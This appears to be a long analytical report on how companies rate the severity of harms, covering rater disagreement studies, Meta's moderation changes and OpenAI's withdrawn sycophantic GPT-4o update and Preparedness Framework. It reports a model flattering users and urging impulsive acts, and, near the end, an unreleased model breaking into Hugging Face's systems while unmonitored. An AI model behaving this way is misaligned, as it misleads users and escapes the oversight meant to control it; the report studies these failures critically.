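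Someone could instead assign a severity level to the whole pattern, but the ratio alone would not be enough to decide it. If each group had sent only 20 applications, and the system had shortlisted 12 people from one and 9 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The result also depends on whether the company counts successes or failures. The telephone company's chatbot solves 70% of dialect speakers' problems and 85% of everyone else's, a ratio of 0.82, which would pass the four-fifths test. But it fails to solve 30% of dialect speakers' problems, twice the 15% rate for everyone else. The ratio also doesn't reflect what people lose, since 0.75 could describe access to job interviews or to free cinema tickets.

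Microsoft studies fairness through a research team rather than through its triage rules. *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* describes how this team worked with the company's accessibility staff on fairness risks to people with disabilities. They began by asking what it means to represent these people fairly, a question that someone sorting incoming reports would have little time to consider.

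### How far people agree about severity

Another possible reason not to grade content is that people disagree about how bad it is. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts in fields such as content moderation, mental health and law, and 12 ordinary social media users. The participants sorted cards for 20 categories of harmful content by severity and explained their choices.

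The researchers used these explanations to derive four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere. Several dimensions, such as vulnerability, are hard to judge from the text alone. The dimensions may partly reflect how moderators already think, because 31 of the 40 experts came from two companies.

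The same team then surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021). Each participant considered 33 kinds and, for each, named the fine they would impose on whoever posted the content and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. They could enter any number. The researchers capped extreme answers, put each person's amounts on a common scale and averaged them.

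No two countries produced the same ranking. For 18 of the 66 kinds, the highest and lowest country rankings were at least 33 places apart, half the length of the list. The ranking of pictures of self-injury varied by 45 places. Countries agreed much more about the top and bottom of the list. Clickbait was last or second to last everywhere, and every country's top six included some harm to vulnerable groups, such as children. Some of the disagreement in the middle must be chance, because each country's averages come from only about 100 answers per item and a small change in an average can shift an item several places.

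The survey also found that severity rises faster and faster towards the top of the ranking. The imaginary fines chosen by US participants implied that child exploitation imagery was almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. When the same people rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale, the averages were 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of less than two. Imaginary fines are a rough measure, but the difference suggests that a five-point scale understates how much worse the most severe harms are than the rest.

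People may disagree even about whether content is harmful. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a diverse group of people in the United States rated 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed careless raters, leaving 104 who had each rated every conversation. Their majority verdict differed from the verdict of Google's safety experts in 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

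That imbalance is larger than it looks, because the scoring method should have made the crowd stricter. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 detailed questions. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so the 34% does not apply to ordinary chats.

Raters' own experiences also affect what they consider toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A company that averages the ratings will therefore understate how toxic the comments seem to the people most likely to be targeted.

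Newer studies find the same difficulty with AI output. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to people with disabilities. Its four annotators ranked the categories of harmful prompts almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about how severe individual prompts were (0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The annotators disagreed on whether 143 of the 525 model responses were harmful or safe. A fifth person settled these cases and called 57 of them harmful, which brought the share of responses judged harmful to 23.6%. This result depended heavily on that person's judgement, since the share would have been about 13% if they had called all 143 safe and 40% if they had called them all harmful.

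The wording of the question also changes the answers. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found each image and then for how harmful others would find it. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also separated the two, and its annotators rated harm to themselves lower than harm to others. For example, Latinx annotators averaged 0.81 for themselves and 1.20 for others. A form that only asks "how harmful is this?" will get a mixture of the two kinds of rating.

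People with the same opinion can give different scores. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that some people use only the ends of a scale, while others give nearly everything the same few scores. Two people who are equally troubled by an image might therefore give it a 2 and a 4.

The researchers propose checking each rater against a reference, either the verdicts of trained raters or those of the rest of the crowd. One measure is whether the items a rater scores higher are more likely to be violations according to the reference. Another is how well the rater's scores separate violations from acceptable items. However, a rater who does badly on both may be careless or may have a different view of what is harmful, so a company that dropped such raters could remove the disagreement it wanted to study.

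### Caution or a gap?

These findings give Microsoft some reason for caution. A single worldwide scale would impose one country's ranking on all the others, and if Microsoft paid by severity, researchers would have an incentive to dispute every rating. Microsoft also describes the field as "an emerging space" and invites reports that could help improve the rules.

But disagreement cannot fully explain this, because Microsoft already grades hateful and violent text on Azure. A grading error there only blocks a message or lets one through, so rough levels may be good enough, as they usually are for triage.

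People also agree most about the extremes, where triage most needs severity levels. Microsoft can rate help with nerve gas as more severe than swearing without deciding whether marijuana sales are worse than vandalism. When it decides what is in scope, it already considers how deep an answer goes and whether the information is available elsewhere. It could use the same criteria to set two or three levels.

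Grading individual reports of unfairness would miss most of the problem. Microsoft could instead rate a measured pattern by the size of the gap between groups, the number of people affected and what they lose. For the CV screener, the gap would be 15 percentage points, and about 150 people would lose a place on the shortlist.

Refusing to rate severity is therefore defensible for insults and other mid-range content whose severity people dispute, but it looks more like a gap for the most dangerous content and for unfair treatment. Microsoft promises to fix critical and important problems first, which cannot cover problems that have no severity rating. Its staff must still choose which content reports to deal with first, and outsiders cannot see how they do it. Meta has been more open about this choice, saying publicly that it concentrates its automated moderation on high-severity content.

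## Meta: concentrating automated moderation on high-severity content

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses severity to decide which rule-breaking posts its software should find and remove, and which can wait until a user complains. When the whole company was still called Facebook, it compared its removal queue to triage in an emergency room, where "the most critical cases go first" (Facebook, 2018). Its judgement of which cases are critical has since changed.

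### The 2020 change to hate-speech detection

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting its software delete hate speech before a human had seen it. The software treated all groups alike, so "White people are stupid" counted the same as a racist slur. Mild insults are more common than vicious ones, and the software mostly found the mild ones. Roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior, according to an internal document from April 2020 described in a Washington Post investigation that the Press Herald carried in 2021. The period this figure covers is unclear. Meanwhile, many slurs against minorities stayed up because Facebook did not let the software delete words that some communities also use about themselves.

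Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that the software also often deleted Black users' posts about experiences of discrimination, since these can involve criticising white people.

Facebook's researchers had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers had sought out white conservatives in Southern states because they expected objections from executives. Although people often disagree about how severe content is, this group's answers were similar to those of other users.

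In December 2019 the researchers proposed that the software automatically delete only attacks on Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race, plus direct threats of violence against anyone. They hoped to add other vulnerable groups later, and users could still report everything else.

Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of this proposal in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups, according to people who spoke to the Post. A document written for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist. Facebook's spokesman said Kaplan objected because of the kinds of hate speech the software would no longer delete.

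That objection has some merit whatever the executives' motives were. The proposal used the group under attack as a proxy for severity, so the software would have left up a vicious comment about Mexicans that wasn't a direct threat while deleting a milder one about Muslims.

The executives did approve the other half of the idea. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which Facebook now classed as "low-sensitivity". Dwoskin and colleagues reported that this led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Facebook also scored types of attack by perceived harm, so that removing "Gay people are disgusting" took priority over removing "Men are pigs".

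Software does not get better at finding the worst attacks just by ignoring the mildest ones. Facebook said it was also working to improve detection of the worst attacks, but people familiar with the project told the Post in 2021 that the company had settled for half-measures, which left minorities more likely to encounter racist language.

### The 2025 change and the cost of wrongful removal

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a much larger shift. The company's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones. For the rest, he said, "we're going to rely on someone reporting an issue" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything.

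eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* lists terrorism, child exploitation and fraud among high-severity violations. According to ASIS International, Meta scaled back its automatic searches for violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. These categories include attacks on minorities, which the 2020 researchers had wanted reviewed first. Meta still automatically hides some less severe content, such as bullying, from teenagers.

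Meta's main argument was that it was removing too many posts that broke no rules. In December 2024 it removed millions of pieces of content a day, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives an example in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Meta took down a drag artist's video over a word the artist was using about themselves, which the rules allow. The Board noted that such removals can affect people's livelihoods.

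A little algebra shows how severity should affect this decision. Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability *p* of breaking the rules. Leaving a violating post up does harm *h*, and deleting an innocent one does harm *c*. Deletion is the better choice when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or in other words when *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the software should delete anything it rates as more than 10% likely to be a violation. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the missed violation is only a ninth as bad, the threshold is 90%, and for trivial violations it may be higher than any probability the software ever assigns. In that case it makes sense to wait for a user to report the content, because the report is extra evidence of a violation.

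This supports Meta's general approach, but where to place bullying or hate speech depends on how large *h* is. Automated moderation can also make many mistakes in severe categories. The EFF, a digital rights group that welcomed the aim of fewer wrongful removals, cites an internal finding that Facebook's classifiers for terrorist content in Arabic were wrong about 77% of the posts they flagged. Deleting everything they flagged would be justified only if missing a terrorist post were more than about three times as bad as deleting an innocent one. That may well be true of a recruitment video, but it is hardly true of a news report that mentions a banned group.

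### Removals and mistakes both fell

Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer. The number of pieces it acted on for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the figure for hateful content on Facebook was the lowest since 2018.

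Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The company had switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them, raised the confidence threshold for others, and in some cases added more layers of review.

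A company can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, without judging them any better. If it deletes 200 posts, 30 of them wrongly, and then deletes only 100 with the same accuracy, its mistakes fall to 15. A more useful measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta estimates by re-examining a sample of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

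The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80–90%, although it left out large spam attacks and may not be strictly comparable. Accuracy has therefore probably improved, but by much less than a 75% fall in mistakes suggests. Much of that fall may have come from Meta removing less content.

Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. Both figures are correct, but only "one in ten removals" measures how often Meta is wrong when it removes something.

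### How Meta measures what stays up

Meta estimates how much violating content people still see by sampling views instead of posts. A view is counted each time content appears on somebody's screen, so a post seen by a million people is far more likely to enter the sample than one seen by ten. Reviewers label each sampled item as violating or not, and prevalence is the share labeled violating. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

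Violations are so rare that estimating their prevalence takes a lot of labelling. With a simple random sample, estimating a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.005 percentage points would take about a million labelled views. For some violations, Meta therefore samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Facebook groups, as Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains. An analyst can correct for this by giving those views less weight. If views in groups are ten times as likely to be picked, each counts a tenth as much. Meta publishes a 95% confidence range, or only an upper limit if it finds too few violations.

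Most categories changed little after January 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The biggest change was in violent and graphic content, which covers disturbing images and is separate from threats and incitement. The figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

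| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In the second quarter of 2025, Meta again reported an increase and attributed it to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so by its own account the policy let through more violent content. But the threefold rise over the whole period does not measure the policy's effect, because reviewers began to label the samples differently partway through. Meta has also said it will use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports, which could shift the figures again.

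The data on hateful content are harder to interpret because Meta changed its rules on such content at the same time. Meta says the prevalence of hateful content remained stable throughout 2025. If removals fell by half and people saw no more of it, many of the earlier removals must have achieved little, which is the best evidence for the new enforcement policy. But Meta (2025) describes the January update to its hateful conduct policy as an attempt to allow more freedom of expression. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so prevalence could remain stable even if people see more of what Meta used to ban.

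### What an average over all views leaves out

Meta acknowledges that, in using prevalence, it assumes the impact of violating content is proportional to how often people view it. Within a category, a view of a mild violation therefore counts as much as a view of a severe one, regardless of who sees it. For example, a threat that a man posts to his former wife counts as one view if only she sees it.

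During the UK riots of 2024, a Facebook user called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. According to the Oversight Board, the post had more than 1,000 views, which is very few for Facebook. The Board still decided that Meta should have removed it because it created a risk of likely and imminent harm.

Overall prevalence can also barely change when harm to a small group rises sharply. Suppose a minority accounts for one in a thousand views on Facebook, and the bullying its members see rises tenfold, from 0.07% of their views to 0.7%. If nothing changes for anybody else, overall prevalence goes from 0.07% to 0.0706%, well within the published range. Even a breakdown by group would be imprecise, because a random sample of a million views would include only about 1,000 from this group, and only about seven of those would show bullying after the rise.

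The measure also excludes private messages and, for bullying, any case that requires a deeper understanding of context, as Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains. A nickname that only a girl's classmates recognise as cruel would therefore not count. A classifier would probably miss it too, so user reports make sense for this kind of violation.

### A study of threats against politicians

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that has criticised the 2025 changes from the start, looked at one small group directly. It used language models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2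 million to 5.6 million, so the last two columns here divide by it:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but the share of comments that were threats rose by only about two-thirds, and the share that were bullying did not rise. Part of the extra volume may be due to Meta recommending more political content, which it began doing around the same time. The number of threats matters more than the rate to a politician worried about safety, but the rate is better for judging the change in moderation.

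Even the rate does not isolate the effect of the policy. The second period began as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and CCDH had no comparison platform whose moderation stayed the same. The classification was about 79% accurate, so many labels are wrong, but the errors would explain the increase only if they had become more common.

Meta questioned the study's conclusions and replied that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech. Stable prevalence does not contradict CCDH, because a few thousand extra threats against 100 people would not move an average over all content views on Facebook.

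CCDH also used Meta's transparency reports to check whether user reports had made up for the drop in automatic removals. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while reports from the public rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. A policy of waiting for reports also works badly if Meta doesn't act on most reports of real violations. In early 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist content on Instagram, and Meta removed 7% of it, according to Israel National News. Some of the rest may have been within Meta's rules, which differ from the ADL's.

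### The Oversight Board's criticism

In April 2025 the Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published no assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked the company to find out whether less automatic detection would hurt some countries more than others, especially those in armed conflict or other crises. It later recommended that Meta check each year how accurately it handles veiled threats, including how many it misses when they target human rights defenders. As part of this check, Meta was to look for better ways to detect threats that are rare but have a high impact.

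Meeting both requests would fill gaps that prevalence leaves. In June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) still listed the company's response to them as "Assessing Feasibility". Meta's most recent human rights report, from December 2025, covers 2024 and leaves out the January changes.

### A budget that followed geography

Meta's integrity reports from 2025 and 2026 do not specify how much money or staff time the company moved from mild violations to severe ones. They mention a new team for drug cartels and other criminal organisations, but don't give its size or cost. They also describe language models that remove harmless posts from the review queue so that reviewers can spend their time on posts more likely to violate the rules. The clearest evidence about Meta's spending is older, and it suggests that spending depended heavily on location.

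About 87% of Facebook's budget against misinformation went to the United States, according to an AFP report in Mizzima on documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world* cites a 2020 summary in which 84% of the company's "global remit/language coverage" for misinformation went to the United States, which had less than 10% of daily users. The other 16% covered everyone else, including India, France and Italy. The United States' share was therefore more than 45 times as large per user as the rest of the world's.

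Equal spending per person would not necessarily be right either. A classifier for English serves many countries, and one for a language with few speakers may cost nearly as much to build. But differences in severity can't easily justify a gap this large, because the company knew that some of the worst dangers were elsewhere. Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook began developing a way in 2019 to identify "at-risk countries", where social cohesion was declining and Facebook might help incite violence. Facebook replied that it had made progress and had teams working on abuse in such places. Nick Clegg, then a vice president, conceded that "we need to do more".

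Newer technology may reduce the cost of serving other countries. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's latest systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the previous ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that holds for hate speech and bullying, Meta could again search for more of the lesser violations while deleting fewer innocent posts than before.

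## OpenAI: a common harm that the launch tests did not score

Meta still measures how much bullying its users see, although it now searches for less of it. OpenAI, by contrast, had no launch test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the update had made the model sycophantic.

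OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses and scoring each response on several *reward signals*, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

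Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Its offline tests scored the model on subjects such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use. Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs up and down, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version.

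None of these checks scored sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the fault, because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used to train the model. Averages also hide rare harms, as with Meta's prevalence figures. Suppose the update pleased most people but led one user in 10,000 into a serious mistake. A trial with 50,000 users would include about five such people, too few to noticeably affect the average. At the same rate, a release to 500 million users would harm about 50,000 people.

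Some of the expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the testers' vague unease, and it relied on the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

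Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers. Under the new rule, the testers' unease in April would have counted formally in the decision, but OpenAI did not say how strong such evidence must be to block a launch. That threshold matters because testers often disagree about a model's tone, so a company cannot reasonably stop a launch for every complaint.

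### Counting users in distress

OpenAI also said the episode had taught it how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show possible signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Platformer converted the shares into people, using ChatGPT's audience of more than 800 million a week:

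| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Although 0.15% is a small share, it amounts to 1.2 million of 800 million users (0.0015 × 800 million), enough to fill a large city. The three groups overlap, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people. The share of messages about suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users does not.

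To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that describe the signs of each problem and distinguish good replies from bad ones. It had outside mental health experts review the guides, then searched real conversations for the signs. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. A system that catches most real cases will also flag many people who are fine.

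For example, suppose 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 80% of them flags 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else, that adds about 560,000 people. The total is 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them are false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but its post gives neither the detector's error rates nor a range around the estimates.

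The period measured also matters, as it did for the telephone company's chatbot. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week. A weekly share is not enough to narrow that range.

These figures also estimate how many people are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would be in distress even if they had never used it, and some may be better off for talking to it. The harm depends on how often ChatGPT replies badly and what the person does next.

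### How much the replies improved

OpenAI says an update to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, made bad replies much rarer. It measured this in real conversations, in an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, and by asking psychiatrists and psychologists to judge about 1,800 replies. It compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 in the first two cases and with GPT-4o in the third:

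| Problem | Fall in bad replies, real conversations | Good replies in the automated test, before and after | Fall in bad replies, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

The clinicians found an improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's other measures suggest. OpenAI had said in 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction from that level would make the total reduction about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. This may be partly because the clinicians judged only difficult conversations. Another likely reason is that, in its own measures, OpenAI counts a reply as good if it follows the company's guides, which were also used to train the model. The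 clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies.

None of these figures shows how many bad replies remain. If ChatGPT used to fail 10% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 failures a week; if it used to fail 1%, 4,200 would remain. The automated test cannot be used to estimate the actual failure rate, because OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to get wrong. Multiplying the test's remaining 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would therefore greatly overstate the number of failures.

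The number of people affected also depends on the total number of users. If the share stayed at 0.15%, growth from 500 million to 800 million weekly users would raise the number showing signs of suicidal planning from 750,000 to 1.2 million. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the shares in 2026, but Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

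OpenAI did make one lasting change to its launch process, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, includes a mental health benchmark and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

OpenAI has a separate process for the gravest dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the model abilities it watches most closely and what it must do when a model becomes too capable. The second version is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the sycophantic update began to reach users. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still applying its thresholds in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2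 System Card* (2026), from November, covers the framework's three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

Under the framework's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a "tracked category", a risk has to meet five criteria. OpenAI decided that persuasion, which it would now handle outside the framework, did not meet them. It published no such assessment of sycophancy or emotional reliance, but the criteria are clear enough to try out:

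| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Sycophancy and emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to a severe harm | Possible, if many separate injuries count together |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly: tests can score replies, but not what users do afterwards |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with harm on the scale defined above | Only in total, never in one conversation |
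| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Debatable: flattery is old, but cheap personal conversation with hundreds of millions of people is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it | No: the harm builds up slowly, and OpenAI can change the model |

The third row is debatable because the definition sets no time limit and does not specify whether the "thousands of people" must be harmed in a single event. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, that is about 62 million person-weeks a year. If a bad reply led to a grave injury in one of every 10,000 of those person-weeks, there would be more than 6,000 such injuries a year. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could be far lower.

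The last criterion excludes this kind of harm more firmly. Six thousand injuries spread over a year are not instantaneous, and each might have been preventable. OpenAI removed the sycophantic update within days, but that could not undo any decision someone had already made on the model's advice.

The framework also covers what a model can do when a determined attacker uses it, whereas sycophancy is how a model tends to behave with ordinary users. Minor updates normally fall outside the framework unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It probably would not have covered the April update even if sycophancy had been on the list.

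### What a place on the list is worth

The framework has two levels, high and critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in the second version because it had not used them in its work. A model that reaches the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level needs them even during development.

These levels can lead OpenAI to redirect a lot of resources. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might be rated critical for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded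 its monitoring, which took roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to generate their output. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the first the company had given to any model.

In April 2025, by contrast, the testers' unease did not delay the GPT-4o update. The two dangers differ greatly in size, so treating them equally would make no sense. But OpenAI treated them differently because only one had a category, a threshold and a prescribed response, not because it had compared their expected harm.

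Even a listed danger can go unmonitored if it is rated too low. Before the break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company that also had to track flattery, bias and bad financial advice in the same process might spend too little time on biological weapons, particularly since people complain about common problems every day and would have no reason to complain about a pandemic until it started.

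The criterion about irreversible harm is also reasonable. OpenAI could release the GPT-4o update, watch what happened and withdraw it, but it cannot learn about engineered pandemics that way. A new biological agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions, by the framework's estimate, and even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths is an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

The prescribed responses would also be a poor fit for diffuse harms such as flattery. Halting development of a model that could help design a new pathogen is reasonable until adequate safeguards exist. But every chatbot flatters people to some extent, and the remedy is usually to adjust its training. Fortune (2025) found that some experts praised the second version's clearer risk categories, while others voiced concerns.

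This defence depends on other policies covering everything that the list leaves out. OpenAI does have such policies, including usage rules, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had a whole section on the subject. But OpenAI had no launch test to enforce that rule, so the policy did not cover sycophancy in practice.

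Coverage has improved now that OpenAI tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance, but it is still patchy in practice. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported the results of more than 4,000 test prompts, some sent before OpenAI launched a version for teenagers and some after. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, the parent accounts received no alerts.

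A ranking orders only the problems that somebody has listed. If OpenAI had ranked its listed launch risks perfectly in April 2025, sycophancy would still have been missing. A company therefore needs some way to take account of unlisted problems, such as complaints, outside research or a tester's right to delay a launch without a failing score.

### One event or a million

Even if sycophancy had been on the list, it could have been rated too low, because most severity levels describe a single event. One flattering answer deserves a low rating, and a million of them would usually each get that same low rating, which leaves out their combined harm. Ratings of recorded AI incidents can miss accumulated harm for the same reason.

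A likelihood rating often fails to correct this. The telephone company's chatbot has a million conversations each quarter and gives bad advice to six desperate customers, with an expected harm of 0.12 serious injuries. If a much larger company used the same chatbot for a billion conversations, the expected harm would be 120 serious injuries a quarter. The severity level would still be critical, and the likelihood level would not change either, because the chance of at least one case would only rise from over 99% to practically 100%. Both companies would score the problem 16, although the expected harm would be a thousand times greater at the larger one.

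The effects on a single user can also add up without any one message looking serious, so a test that rates replies one by one would miss them. OpenAI has since begun work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, from signals spread across messages, starting with self-harm and harm to others.

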